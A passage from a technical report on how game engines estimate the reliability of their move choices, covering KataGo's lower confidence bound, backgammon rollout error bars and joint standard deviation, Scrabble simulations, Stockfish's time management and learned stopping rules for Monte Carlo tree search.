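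The bound corrects a weakness in the rule of playing the most-visited move. Suppose move A has 1,000 visits and an average of 55%, while move B has 400 visits and an average of 60% because its average rose late in the search. If the standard deviation of the playouts is 6.3 points for both moves, A's bound is 54.0% and B's is 58.4%, so the engine plays B even though A has more visits. A move with three visits and a high average due to luck isn't chosen, because its margin is too wide. KataGo also requires a move to have a reasonable share of the most-visited move's visits.

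The sample answer in KataGo's documentation looks wrong at first. KataGo searched an opening position with 500 visits, nearly all of them on the move Q5. Q5 has a win rate of 0.867 but a "lower" bound of 0.874. The explanation is that the figures describe the opponent's chances. A setting determines whose side they are given from, and KataGo ranks Q5 first even though it has the lowest win rate of the four moves listed and the smallest lead in points (8.2, compared with 12 or more for the others). That ranking only makes sense if the player to move wants the numbers to be low. Converting them gives:

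| Move | Visits | Win rate as reported | Bound as reported | Win rate for the player to move | Bound for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 495 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| D4 | 2 | 0.937 | 1.937 | 6.3% | −93.7% |
| Q16 | 1 | 0.939 | 1.939 | 6.1% | −93.9% |
| D16 | 1 | 0.935 | 1.935 | 6.5% | −93.5% |

For the player to move, Q5's bound is 0.7 points below its win rate, as it should be. The sample lists Black as that player, apparently by mistake. In the accompanying query, Black starts with two extra stones, White moves, and Black replies, so it is White's turn and Black has the large lead.

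One or two playouts are too few to estimate a spread. In the sample, moves with so few playouts have a margin of exactly 1, so their bounds fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. According to the documentation, this can happen because the calculation does not strictly keep bounds within that range. Software that displays the bound or uses it in a rule should leave out moves with very few visits.

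The sample also suggests that KataGo calculates a margin in utility and rescales it to win rate, rather than calculating the bound from win rates. Utility is the quantity the search maximises. It combines the win rate with the score, and the output includes a bound on it too. Q5's margin in utility is 0.0208, which is 2.8 times its margin in win rate. The moves with few visits have the same ratio, with a bound of 2.8 in utility and a margin of 1 in win rate. If KataGo does rescale the margin, differences in score between playouts would widen the bound on the win rate even when the playouts predict the same winner.

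### Why the bound is not a confidence interval

If errors were independent and normally distributed, the true value would be more than five standard errors below the estimate about once in 3.5 million cases. KataGo's bound is far less reliable than that, because the playouts in a single search are not independent.

Q5's margin of 0.74 points implies a standard error of 0.15 points and a spread, s, of about 3.3 points between playouts. If the errors of any two playouts had a correlation of 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the variance of the average over N playouts would be s² × (1 + (N − 1) × 0.1) / N instead of s²/N. The standard error would rise from 0.15 points to 1.05, so the margin of 0.74 points would cover less than one standard error. More search would barely help, because the standard error could not fall below 1.04 points however many playouts were added.

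KataGo's development provides evidence that the network's errors are shared across the search tree. In late 2020 the project introduced subtree value bias correction, which adjusts for mistakes that the network repeats in many variations. The search groups positions by the last two moves and the arrangement of stones around the latest one. For each group, it records how far the network's evaluations differed from the results of deeper search, then subtracts 35% of the average difference from the network's evaluation of every position in the group. This gained 30 to 60 Elo, which could not have happened if errors in different parts of the tree were independent.

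The bound also falls slowly when the search finds a refutation. In Spight's thread, moha imagined two moves that stand at 70% and 65% after a few thousand visits, when the search suddenly refutes the leading move. Suppose the leader has 5,000 visits with a spread of 5 points, and each later playout returns 30%. After 500 more playouts, the average has fallen only to 66.4%. The bound, with k = 5, is 65.5%, which is still above the other move's average and more than 35 points above the result of each new playout.

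So the bound is a sensible way to compare moves within one search, where much of the error affects both moves, but a poor basis for telling a person that the win rate is "at least" a certain value.

Repeating the search measures more directly how much its result depends on chance. KataGo normally reuses stored network evaluations, which would make a repeat too similar to the original, but its documentation describes a command that clears them. The engine then evaluates positions in newly chosen rotations and reflections of the board. The differences between such runs reflect the correlations that the formula ignores, but not errors that all the runs share.

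### Predicted error in chess

An experimental version of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) copied both of KataGo's 2021 methods. It weights playouts as KataGo does, except that it predicts error only in the expected result, since chess has no score in points. Lc0's notes on the experiment report that this gained 20 Elo in slower games, which corresponds to scoring about 53%. The recommended settings appear to cap a playout's weight at 1.03, so the method works almost entirely by giving uncertain playouts less weight. Scaling exploration by the spread of playouts gained about 10 Elo in fast games and 5 in slower ones, and the notes advise against using it until it has been tested more.

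*Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Růžička, 2023) reports worse results with the same pair of ideas in CrazyAra, an engine for chess and for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Multiplying the exploration bonus by the standard deviation, as KataGo does, lowered the engine's strength by between 217 and 1,079 Elo. Losses that large suggest a problem with the implementation. Růžička notes that if the initial variance is zero, multiplication removes the bonus at the start of the search. KataGo avoids this by mixing in a starting estimate. A milder version, which added half the variance to the bonus, still lost all six of its matches against the original engine, by about 6 to 36 Elo.

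Růžička ran out of time to train a network to predict its error, but compared the existing network's evaluations with the results of short searches in crazyhouse games. On a scale from −1 to 1, they differed by 0.53 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The search therefore changed some evaluations much more than others, so there was variation for a network to predict. Růžička did not test whether a network could predict it before the search.

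The official releases of Leela Chess Zero do not appear to have adopted the method. Lc0's *Releases* records that version 0.31 added support for the newer family of networks with several alternative outputs, which the experimental version uses. Version 0.32.0, from August 2025, included a preview of a different search algorithm, previously in a separate branch, but its release notes do not mention weighting by uncertainty. Version 0.32.1, from November 2025, consisted mostly of fixes. Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, reported that as of April 2026 the developers hoped to publish another release soon and were considering more network outputs and changes to the training data after that.

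## Estimating the chance that the chosen move is best by repeated play

KataGo's lower confidence bound is a poor margin of error because the playouts in a search depend on one another. Backgammon programs can get independent results by playing a position out many times with fresh dice, so the usual formulas for the error of an average apply. These programs were already printing error bars by 2002, and some now add a percentage that looks like the chance that a move is best.

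### Rollouts

A rollout is a series of games that the program plays against itself from one position. It estimates the position's equity, the average number of points a player wins per game. An ordinary win is worth 1 point, a gammon (a win before the opponent has removed any checkers) 2, and a backgammon (an even more lopsided win) 3. A player can also offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede.

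The manual for GNU Backgammon, an open-source program, compares a rollout to drawing balls from an urn. In its example, 100 balls give 53 wins, 31 losses, 9 gammon wins, 6 gammon losses and one backgammon win. The average is +0.31 points and the standard deviation about 1.2, so the standard error is 1.2/√100, or 0.12. (The manual gives +0.26 and 0.06, which don't match its own counts.) Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take more than 57,000 games.

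Eide (1994), in *confidence intervals for rollouts*, argued that every rollout should come with a confidence interval. In Eide's example, a program wins 3,037 of 4,000 games, or 75.9%, with a 97% interval of about 1.5 percentage points either way (Eide mistakenly gives 1.3). The interval includes 75%, roughly the point at which the opponent should concede rather than accept a double, so Eide recommended playing more games before deciding.

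Programs need far fewer games if they subtract luck from the results, a method called variance reduction. After each roll, the program compares its evaluation of the new position with the average of its evaluations over all 36 possible rolls. If the average is −0.10 and the actual roll leads to +0.25, the player was lucky by 0.35 points, and the program deducts that amount from the player's result. Good and bad luck average to zero over the 36 rolls, so the deductions don't change the expected result even if the evaluations are poor, though poor evaluations remove less of the luck. Zare (2002) estimates in *Rollouts* that the method cuts the number of games needed by a factor of ten or more when the program evaluates the position well, and perhaps three when it doesn't.

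Variance reduction in a rollout has to compare the evaluation after each roll with the average over all possible rolls. In *Rollouts and variance reduction*, a newsgroup thread started by Midas (1998), Michael Zehr described a version that instead compares each new evaluation with the program's evaluation before the roll. Brian Sheppard, who wrote the Scrabble program Maven, pointed out that these changes add up to V − E₀, where V is the result of the game and E₀ is the program's first evaluation. Subtracting half of this total from V leaves ½V + ½E₀, an effect Sheppard called "bias introduction". If the true value is 0.50 and the first evaluation was 0.30, the rollout converges to 0.40, with a small standard error.

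In Zare's own rollouts of one position, the program Snowie 3 needed 21,600 games to reach a margin of ±0.013 at its fastest setting, which had no variance reduction. At a slower setting with variance reduction, it reached ±0.008 in 1,440 games. Each game at the slower setting reduced the uncertainty as much as about 40 games at the fastest, though it took longer to play.

### Comparing two plays

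Zare also worked through a choice between two plays. A player who has rolled 3-1 can hit an opposing checker or build a blocking point. Snowie played 108 short games after each, stopping after five turns and using its evaluation of the position reached. With 95% intervals, the results were:

- hitting: 0.030 ± 0.006
- building the point: 0.013 ± 0.008

Hitting leads by 0.017. The errors are almost independent, so the 95% margin for the difference is √(0.006² + 0.008²) = 0.010, and the interval for the lead runs from 0.007 to 0.027. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error of the difference is 0.0051 and the lead is about 3.3 standard errors.

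Checking whether the two intervals overlap is too strict a test. If each move's estimate had a margin of ±0.008 and the lead was 0.014, the intervals would overlap, but the margin for the difference would be 0.011, so the lead would still be significant.

Backgammon players call the standard error of the difference between two plays' results the joint standard deviation, or JSD. GNU Backgammon uses it to decide when to stop a rollout. In February 2003 a user named Nis asked for an option to roll out "until certain". Segrave (2003), in *Problem using command files for rollouts*, proposed stopping once the best play's lead exceeded a chosen number of JSDs. Nis asked what would happen if the leader's result then fell and brought a discarded play back into contention. Segrave was inclined to have the program print a warning and let the user extend the rollout by hand.

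By July the program had two such options, described in Segrave's *Rollout bugs (j.s.d. options)* (2003). One stops rolling out any play that has fallen too far behind, and the other ends the whole rollout when a best play has emerged. Zare's rollout would stop with a limit of 3 JSDs but continue with a limit of 4.

Developers weren't sure what level of confidence a given limit represented. Segrave (2003), in *std and j.s.d*, asked whether a lead of 1.96 JSDs should correspond to 97.5% confidence rather than 95%, since half of the remaining 5% consists of cases where the leading play is even better than it looks. For a single comparison planned in advance, 97.5% is right, but a program that keeps checking is more likely to find a false winner by chance. If two plays are equal and the program tests them at ten evenly spaced points with a limit of 1.96, one will appear significantly better at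 some point about 19% of the time.

### What the percentage means

eXtreme Gammon, first released in 2009, prints an interval and a percentage for each play. Chow, in *Answers to Chow's Checkerplay Challenge #3*, reproduces its output for a set of problems, including these close decisions, each with 5,184 games per play:

| Leading play | Second play | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| −0.349 ± 0.004 | −0.358 ± 0.008 | 98.4% and 1.6% |
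| −0.153 ± 0.005 | −0.156 ± 0.006 | 79.1% and 20.9% |
| +0.447 ± 0.007 | +0.447 ± 0.007 | 51.6% and 48.4% |

The percentages appear to come from the lead and the JSD. In the first row, the JSD is √(0.004² + 0.008²)/1.96, or 0.0046. The printed lead is 0.010, about 2.2 JSDs. A normal distribution has 98.6% of its area below that point, which matches the printed 98.4% within rounding.

The 98.4% is easily misread as the chance that the first play is better. In November 2009, GNU Backgammon's developers discussed whether to display a percentage of this kind instead of the JSD. Massimiliano Maini favoured it and described the figure as the confidence that the top play beats the second. Chow (2009), in *Rollout jsd, statsig etc. [LONG]*, objected that the calculation gives a significance level, which is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the plays were exactly equal. A significance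 level of 1.6% doesn't mean that the second play has a 1.6% chance of being better.

Chow illustrated the difference with a bag of 1,000 marbles, some white and some black. Someone draws ten, and eight are white. What is the probability that the bag contains more black marbles than white? Chow described three ways of answering but left out the numbers, which are added here:

- Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that every possible number of white marbles was equally likely at the start. Given the draw, the probability of a black majority is about 3.2%.
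- Helen, who tests hypotheses, declines to give a probability. She says only that if the bag were evenly split, eight or more white marbles would turn up about 5.4% of the time.
- Stan, a student, assumes that each marble had an 80% chance of being white, because 80% of the sample was. He then calculates the chance that a bag filled this way would have a black majority, which is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

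Chow considered Bob's and Helen's answers defensible, but not Stan's. Stan assumes the estimate is right and then asks how likely it is to be wrong. GNU Backgammon's developers had considered a similar calculation, which treated the estimated equities as the true ones, for rollouts of several plays.

Maini replied that the different measures are usually very close and that any of them can show whether a rollout needs more games. The measures are often close when only two plays are compared. If the errors are normal and every possible difference between the plays was equally likely beforehand, Bob's method and Helen's give the same number, so the second play in the first row does have a 1.6% chance of being better. Chow still wanted the program to describe its calculation correctly: "If it computes A then it should say that it's computing A." According to Chow's next message, Maini thought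 that documenting everything the program computes would be a tremendous task, but promised to try to avoid wrong statements.

Chow's demand matters in practice because the answer can depend on what was assumed likely beforehand. Suppose experience shows that the differences between reasonable plays in similar positions have a standard deviation of only 0.005 points. A lead of 0.010 is then partly luck, and the 98.4% falls to about 94%. Users can make this correction only if they know what the program calculated.

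The probability that a play is the best of many differs from the probability that it beats any one rival. If a play has a 95% chance of beating each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four could be as low as 80%. eXtreme Gammon's percentages add up to 100% across all plays, as probabilities of being best should. But only two plays are in contention in Chow's close decisions, so we can't tell from these examples how the program handles three or more.

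The percentage also does not show how large a mistake would be. In the table's second row, the leading play has about a one in five chance of being worse, but if it is, the difference is probably tiny. Taken at face value, the figures imply that choosing the leading play loses an average of about 0.0005 points per game compared with always choosing the better one. Zare recommends accepting "the plays are close" as a result instead of extending a rollout until one play is clearly ahead.

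In 2011 users were still asking GNU Backgammon's developers to print each play's JSDs. One user explained in the thread *Listing JSDs in rollouts* (which includes Hickey, 2011) that the output did not show whether a rollout had reached its limit or been stopped by hand.

### What the interval leaves out

A rollout's interval estimates the average result the program would get over unlimited games against itself at the same settings. That average can differ from the result expected with perfect play or with the two human players.

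Zare rolled out one position at ten settings, using programs that were current in 2002. Four of the results were:

| Program and setting | Games | Equity, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish, level 6 | 9,000 | 0.464 ± 0.004 |
| Snowie 3, no lookahead | 21,600 | 0.505 ± 0.013 |
| Snowie 3, one turn of lookahead | 1,440 | 0.509 ± 0.008 |
| Snowie 3, two turns of lookahead | 360 | 0.542 ± 0.017 |

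The first and last results differ by 0.078, nearly nine standard errors, which is too much for sampling error to plausibly explain. The programs were playing the position differently, and more games would only have made the estimate for each program more precise.

Zare chose a position in which one side has almost no decisions to make, so the other side makes nearly all the mistakes, and every rollout should underrate that side. The highest results came from the settings with the most lookahead and are probably the most accurate. Jellyfish's result had the narrowest interval of the ten and was probably the least accurate.

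In another of Zare's examples, both players are removing their last checkers, and a database gives the exact equities as 0.815 for doubling the stakes again and 0.775 for waiting. Snowie's rollout of 2,592 games gave 0.812 ± 0.002 for doubling and 0.827 ± 0.003 for waiting. The rollout favored the wrong action by about eight standard errors, so a percentage calculated from these figures would have rounded to 100%. It was wrong because Snowie also played the opponent and, if the player waited, would accept a double on the next turn that it should have refused. Waiting was therefore better against Snowie, but not against an opponent who would refuse that double.

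Newer programs can make such errors too. In September 2020, participants in the discussion *Bug in rollout* (Heled, 2020) doubted a GNU Backgammon rollout because a quick calculation put one side's risk of losing a gammon at only about 2%. One of them recorded the games and saw that the program was bringing its checkers home very badly. The interval would not have revealed this. Yep (2009) had stated this limitation in *Rolling out higher SD plays more*, which proposed a faster way to find the best play, "ignoring all systematic errors that gnubg may make".

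### Errors that two plays share

Systematic errors that affect both plays mostly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, as Wu noted of similar moves in Go. GNU Backgammon's manual gives this as a reason why rollouts that stop early are better at choosing between plays than at measuring a position's equity. A player deciding whether to accept a double needs the equity itself, and that estimate still contains the full error.

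Sampling errors can cancel in the same way. Before doing a longer rollout of an early position, Zare ran five short ones, of 36 games each, to decide whether to double:

| Rollout | Equity after doubling | Equity without doubling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.829 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.637 | −0.012 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.042 |

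Snowie calculated both equities from the same games, so good dice raised them together. If the equities had been independent, the differences between them would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15, but the actual figure is 0.055. The JSD formula, which assumes independence, would therefore make the comparison look almost three times as uncertain as it is. Montgomery (2002), in *Confidence intervals from rollouts*, suggested a paired t-test instead, which uses the differences directly.

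How much the errors cancel depends on how similar the plays are. Zare would use a rollout that stops early to choose between two ways of separating the rearmost checkers, but not to decide whether to hit, because hitting leads to a different kind of game. In the endgame with the known answer, the error was −0.003 for doubling and +0.052 for waiting, so almost nothing cancelled. A printed percentage is therefore more trustworthy when the two plays lead to similar positions, and a strong human player's judgment is most likely to help when they lead to different ones.

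### Simulations in Scrabble

Scrabble players draw tiles at random and can't see their opponent's tiles. Macondo, an open-source engine, simulates what might follow each of perhaps 15 candidate plays. In every iteration, it deals the opponent a random rack from the unseen tiles, plays a few turns, and records the difference in score and the value of the tiles left on each rack. In one iteration from its documentation, a player opens with QI for 22 points, the opponent replies with INTIFADA for 98, and the player adds 18, ending 58 points behind. Few iterations go so badly, and the averages begin to settle after a few hundred iterations.

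BestBot, which runs on Macondo, looks at least five turns ahead. According to Woogles' *The Mathematics and Algorithms behind BestBot* (2025), it periodically drops plays that can no longer turn out best and spends the time saved on the remaining plays. It decides which to drop with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two plays' average results by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of a play's results and n is the number of iterations. The divisor is the same quantity as the JSD in backgammon. BestBot won about 56% to 57% of its games against settings equivalent to the championship player of Quackle, an older program. Quackle also uses simulation and lets the user specify some of the opponent's tiles.

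Cesar's Blog's *Bayesian Rack Inference in Macondo* (2026) gives an example from the 2018 US championship. Joel Sherman had exchanged two tiles, which suggested that the five he kept were good. Nigel Richards could play QAT for 24 points or exchange O and Q. When Macondo took Sherman's exchange into account, it gave Richards these chances of winning:

- exchanging: 43.28% ± 0.73
- QAT: 43.11% ± 0.73

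The difference is far smaller than its margin of error. According to the blog, exchanging would come first in about 73 of 100 repeated runs. That figure measures how repeatable the ranking is, not how likely exchanging is to be the best play. Using four times as many iterations in each run would raise it to about 89%, even though the position would be the same.

The choice also depends on an assumption that the intervals don't cover. If Macondo deals Sherman a random rack, QAT ranks first. Exchanging ranks first only when the simulation gives more weight to racks that would explain Sherman's previous move. Running more iterations with random racks would only raise the program's estimated confidence in QAT. The simulated players also introduce systematic error, because they choose their moves with a simple evaluation and don't look ahead.

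Inferring the opponent's tiles adds sampling error. Macondo tests each possible rack with only 200 iterations, so a win probability near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. According to Cesar's Blog, noise of that size can change the weight the program gives a rack by a factor of 16.

When one tile remains in the bag, Macondo doesn't need to sample, because it can try each of the eight tiles that might be there and solve the endgame that follows. If a play wins in six of the eight equally likely cases, its chance of winning is exactly 75%, provided both sides then play perfectly.

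### What chess would need

Dice and hidden tiles give a program a reason to play out the same position repeatedly, and each chance event has a known probability. Chess has no chance events or hidden information, so an engine that always chooses the same move in the same position would play the same game every time, and repeating it would add no information.

A chess rollout would therefore need an artificial source of variety, such as choosing at random among moves with nearly equal evaluations. The engine could then play many games after each candidate move and use the JSD formula to compare the average results. Users did a rollout of this kind in Go when they had Elf play the 50 games against itself. But as Wu and Michel pointed out, the result depends on how the games vary. More randomness would produce more mistakes and might change the ranking of the moves, and there is no equivalent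 of fair dice to determine the right amount.

Telling close moves apart would also take many games. Suppose Stockfish's curve gives a position a 7.5% chance of a win and a 92.4% chance of a draw. If two moves' expected scores differed by one percentage point, separating them by 3.3 standard errors, as in Zare's example, would take about 3,800 independent games for each move. Without draws, the same expected scores would require about 54,000 games for each move, because the results would vary more. Variance reduction could reduce the number of games if the engine adjusted each result for the effect of its random choices, by comparing the move it randomly picked with the average of the moves it might have picked. The interval would still leave out the engine's systematic errors, as it does in backgammon.

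## Estimating whether more search would change the move

A chess engine's search gives some indication of how settled its choice of move is. The engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2 and so on, and may change its preferred move at any step. Move stability means the preferred move stays the same as the search gets longer. Predicting stability would answer only one of this report's opening questions, whether more search would change the move, but a person deciding how long to wait needs that answer. Engines already use rough signs of stability to decide how long to spend on each move.

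### How late a move can change

*Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) gives an example from the 2008 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight, and Viswanathan Anand refuted the capture with a knight move five turns later. In Regan's analysis, Stockfish 6 rated the capture poorly at low depths, rated it favorably from depth 9 to depth 14, and found the refutation at depth 15. A search stopped at depth 14 would have rated a losing move favorably at six consecutive depths.

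Regan and Tamal Biswas studied how such swings relate to human play. Players rated about 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when its value hardly rose as the engine searched deeper, but only 30% of the time when it rose a lot. In a larger set of games from 2010 to 2014, with over a million moves, they recorded the depth at which the engine exposed the players' mistakes. That depth grew with the players' ratings, but even for the best players it was barely above 10, which an engine reaches in milliseconds.

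Strong human players also tend to misjudge the positions in which an engine changes its move late in its search. An unstable choice is therefore a good reason to search longer, but a weaker reason to trust a human's choice instead.

### How Stockfish uses stability to set its thinking time

In a timed game, Stockfish starts with a base time for each move and multiplies it by factors that depend on how the search is going. A 2025 copy of Stockfish's source code uses these signals:

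| Signal | How Stockfish measures it | Effect on thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Falling score | The drop since the previous turn's search and over the last four depths | × 0.58 if the score holds steady, up to × 1.68 if it falls |
| Age of the choice | Whether the best move has stood for more than eight depths | × 0.67 if it has, × 1.42 if it has not |
| Recent changes | A count of changes of best move, halved at each new depth | × 0.99 with no changes, × 2.84 just after one |
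| Effort | The share of searched positions that follow the top move | At 97% or more, Stockfish can stop after 65% of the calculated time |

The figures for the age of the choice assume that Stockfish's choice on the previous turn was still unsettled when it moved. If that choice was stable, both figures are higher, because Stockfish now spends some of the time it saved on that turn. The figure of 2.84 is for a search on one processor thread. With more threads, Stockfish averages the count across them.

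Suppose the base time is 10 seconds. If the score is steady and the best move has not changed for a long time, Stockfish allots 3.9 seconds, or as little as 2.5 if nearly all of the search has gone into that move. If the best move has just changed, it allots 23 seconds. If the score has also dropped sharply, it allots 68 seconds, unless that exceeds the maximum for the move. The same position can therefore get more than 15 times as much search time, depending on what the search finds.

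In April 2026, the developers changed the effort signal to take effect gradually rather than at a fixed cut-off, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260415-1803* (2026). In the longer of two tests, the new version won 58,279 of 227,100 games and lost 57,591, a gain of about 1 Elo. Later that month, the developers simplified the step that depends on how long the current choice has stood, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260426-0735* (2026) describes as a calculation of "move stability".

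These factors are not probabilities and would be hard to convert into them. The developers keep a setting if it wins more games, or if it simplifies the code without winning fewer. In 2020 they doubled the weight of recent changes for a gain of about 0.8 Elo, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020). A setting chosen this way depends on the chance that the move will change, how much a better move would be worth, and what else the engine could do with the time. So if Stockfish nearly triples its thinking time after a change, we can't infer that another change is three times as likely.

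The signals also have no effect in an open-ended search, which is how people usually analyse a position. A May 2026 correction to the effort count, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0947* (2026), affects Stockfish only when it is managing a clock.

### Stopping when the runner-up cannot catch up

Monte Carlo tree search allows a stricter test. If the engine always plays the move with the most visits, the choice is final once the runner-up can no longer catch up in the playouts that remain. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call this rule STOP. The search ends when

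remaining playouts × p < visits of the top move − visits of the runner-up

The number p is the estimated share of the remaining playouts that will go to the runner-up. Setting p = 1 assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up receives all of them. Suppose an engine plans 10,000 playouts. After 6,000, the top move has 4,500 visits and the runner-up has 400. Even if the runner-up received all 4,000 remaining playouts, it would finish 100 visits behind, so the engine can stop.

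This is the only signal here that gives certainty, and only about the planned search. The move will not change before that search ends, provided the program has correctly estimated how many playouts it has time for. If the plan were 20,000 playouts, the move could still change. The guarantee also fails for engines that choose moves by lower confidence bound, as KataGo does, because a move with fewer visits can have a higher bound.

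The strict rule can never save more than half the planned time. Until the halfway point, enough playouts remain for a move with no visits at all to overtake the leader. A smaller p allows earlier stops but gives up the guarantee. Baier and Winands tested both versions in four games, including Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, and Catch the Lion, a tiny form of shogi:

| Game | Time saved with p = 1 | Best p found | Time saved with that p | Win rate with that p |
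|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 31.1% | 0.9 | 34.5% | 65.0% |
| Breakthrough | 24.7% | 0.3 | 47.7% | 58.2% |
| Othello | 23.1% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 54.8% |
| Catch the Lion | 32.4% | 0.2 | 68.5% | 60.4% |

The opponent was the same program, dividing its remaining time evenly over the moves it expected to make. The program with STOP expected to cut many searches short, so it planned longer ones from the start of the game. To check whether spending more time on early moves explained the gains, Baier and Winands built players that copied STOP's average time for each turn without using the rule. In Connect-4 the copy won 55.1% of its games, so the timing explained part of the gain. In the other three games the copy did no better than the opponent, so the gain came from choosing the right searches to cut short. This is evidence that the visit counts identify decisions that more search is unlikely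 to change.

They also tested two rules for searching longer. One extends the search when the most-visited move doesn't have the highest average value, a sign that another move may soon overtake it. This rule helped in Go and the four other games, although in Go most of the benefit came from spending more time early. The other rule extends the search when the top two moves have similar numbers of visits. It helped in every game except Othello, where the program won exactly half its games.

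Baier and Winands suggest that Othello may have many positions in which two moves stay close and more search doesn't improve the choice, either because the moves are equally good or because the program can't tell them apart in the time available. Closeness between two moves is therefore weak evidence that the decision is worth more time or a person's attention.

### Predicting whether a search has settled

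Baier and Winands proposed training a neural network to decide when to stop searching. *Learning to Stop* (Lan, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) did this for Go and NoGo, a game played with Go stones in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. Unlike the rules above, this method explicitly estimates whether the search is still uncertain.

They begin by choosing a maximum number of playouts, N_max, and treat the values at the end of that search as the truth. Let R(n) be the final value of whichever move the search prefers after n playouts. The search is uncertain after n playouts if

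R(N_max) − R(n′) ≥ ε for some n′ from n to N_max

where ε is a small tolerance. In words, the search is uncertain if it will still prefer a clearly worse move at some later point, even if it prefers a good one now.

For example, suppose the final values of three moves are 0.30 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.10 for C, and ε is 0.05. The search ranks B first initially, C from playout 200 to 300, then B again until playout 900, and A after that. Up to playout 300 the search counts as uncertain, because it still ranks C first or will do so later. From playout 301 it counts as certain, even though it will still switch from B to A, because the final values of those two moves differ by less than ε. On the symmetrical Go board described at the start, a search that alternated between the two winning moves would count as certain as long as it ended with similar values for both.

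Lan and colleagues first measured how soon searches settle. In 19×19 Go, with a maximum of 6,400 playouts, more than 62% of positions needed only one. That first playout only evaluates the current position, so the network's initial preference was already good enough. The average across all positions was 692 playouts, so those that needed more than one averaged about 1,800.

They then compared three ways of producing a number u, where a higher u means the search is more likely to be uncertain:

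- **The engine's existing network.** A calibration method called temperature scaling raises the network's prior for each move to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, and u is one minus the largest. With priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, u is 0.40 at τ = 1, 0.22 at τ = 0.5 and 0.48 at τ = 1.5.
- **A position-only network.** This second network looks at the position before the search and predicts directly whether the search is uncertain under the definition above.
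- **A search-aware network.** This one also receives the state of the search: each move's prior, share of visits, average value and standard deviation. It gets the last three again for the most recent half of the playouts, so it can detect a search that has begun to turn towards another move.

The existing network's u counts a switch to an equally good move as a mistake, and it can't reflect anything the search finds.

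During play, the program checks u before the search and at one or more later points, and stops if u is below a threshold. In NoGo, Lan and colleagues played this program against an ordinary search with 1,600 playouts per move:

| Method | Average playouts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network, τ = 1 | 925 | 48.6% |
| Position-only network | 801 | 49% |
| The same, plus a search-aware check at 160 playouts | 715 | 49.2% |
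| The same, with the check at 800 playouts instead | 591 | 48.5% |
| The same, plus the STOP rule | 555 | 48.5% |

Each win rate has a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points, so none of these results differs clearly from 50%. An ordinary search limited to 925 playouts won only about 42% of its games, and stopping at random did much worse than an ordinary search with the same average number of playouts. The predictions therefore help identify which searches can end early.

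The program can also use the time it saves to search longer on other moves. When it could use up to 4,000 playouts on a difficult move, it won 61.4% of its games against the ordinary search, averaging 1,584 playouts to its opponent's 1,600.

Lan and colleagues report a speed-up of about 2.5 times at a similar win rate. In a harder test that allowed both sides up to 6,400 playouts, their program used an average of 2,453 and won 46.5% of games, while an ordinary search with 2,400 playouts won only 34%. The method clearly helps, but the program lost some strength, about 24 Elo, as its score was about three standard errors below even. On a 9×9 Go board, with thresholds they had not tuned, it used 59% of the playouts and won 45.3% of games.

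### Why 92% accuracy is not enough

All three predictors were more than 92% accurate, but accuracy is a weak measure here because fewer than 10% of the NoGo positions were still uncertain after 160 playouts. Always predicting "settled" at that point would be right more than 90% of the time without identifying any of the uncertain positions.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the prediction. If the dividing line is 50%, predictions of 1% and 49% both count as "settled", and both are correct if the move doesn't change. A predictor can be accurate without being calibrated, and Lan and colleagues did not report how often searches with a given prediction turned out to be uncertain. They borrowed a calibration method for the existing network, but even there they compared temperatures by how many games the program won. The best result they highlighted came from τ = 1, which leaves the priors unchanged.

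The search-aware network's output may be poorly calibrated because of how the network was trained. Uncertain positions were rare, so Lan and colleagues removed many of the easy ones from the training data and showed the network the uncertain ones more often. This helps a network recognise rare cases but makes it overestimate how common they are. Suppose 10% of positions are uncertain, but they make up half of the training examples. If the network learns those examples perfectly, an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of 10%, and an output of 10% to a real chance of about 1.2%. The output still ranks positions correctly, which is enough for applying a threshold, but it has to be corrected before it can be read as a percentage.

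Lan and colleagues set the thresholds low because searching too long wastes some playouts, while stopping too early can lose the game with a single move. If a program stopped too early on 8% of its moves, and the errors were independent, it would do so at least once in 92% of games in which it made 30 moves. Lan and colleagues chose thresholds at which the program would identify more than 96% of the positions that needed further search. If 10% of positions need more search and the program misses 4% of those, it stops too early on 0.4% of its moves, or at least once in about 11% of such games. They set the threshold at 0.1 for the position-only network and between 0.025 and 0.2 for the search-aware network, and allowed higher thresholds later in the search, when the predictions are usually better. They also wanted low thresholds as a margin of safety for positions unlike those in the training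 data.

Lan and colleagues mention asking an expert as one use for uncertainty estimates, but their experiments used the estimates only to stop searches. The thresholds could in principle serve both purposes, but "certain" here only means that the search's current result matches its result at N_max. Like KataGo's predicted error, the estimate can't reveal a mistake that the longer search also makes.

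### ProbCut and confidence levels in Othello

Othello programs attach a percentage to a search in a different way, based on ProbCut. This method, which Michael Buro published in 1995, speeds up alpha-beta search by using a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one. Lan and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for future work.

The programmer first runs both searches on many positions and fits a line to the results:

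deep value = a × shallow value + b + error

The standard deviation of the errors, σ, indicates how reliable the prediction is. During a game, alpha-beta search often depends only on whether a position's value exceeds some bound. If the shallow search makes it likely enough that the value exceeds the bound, the program skips the deep search.

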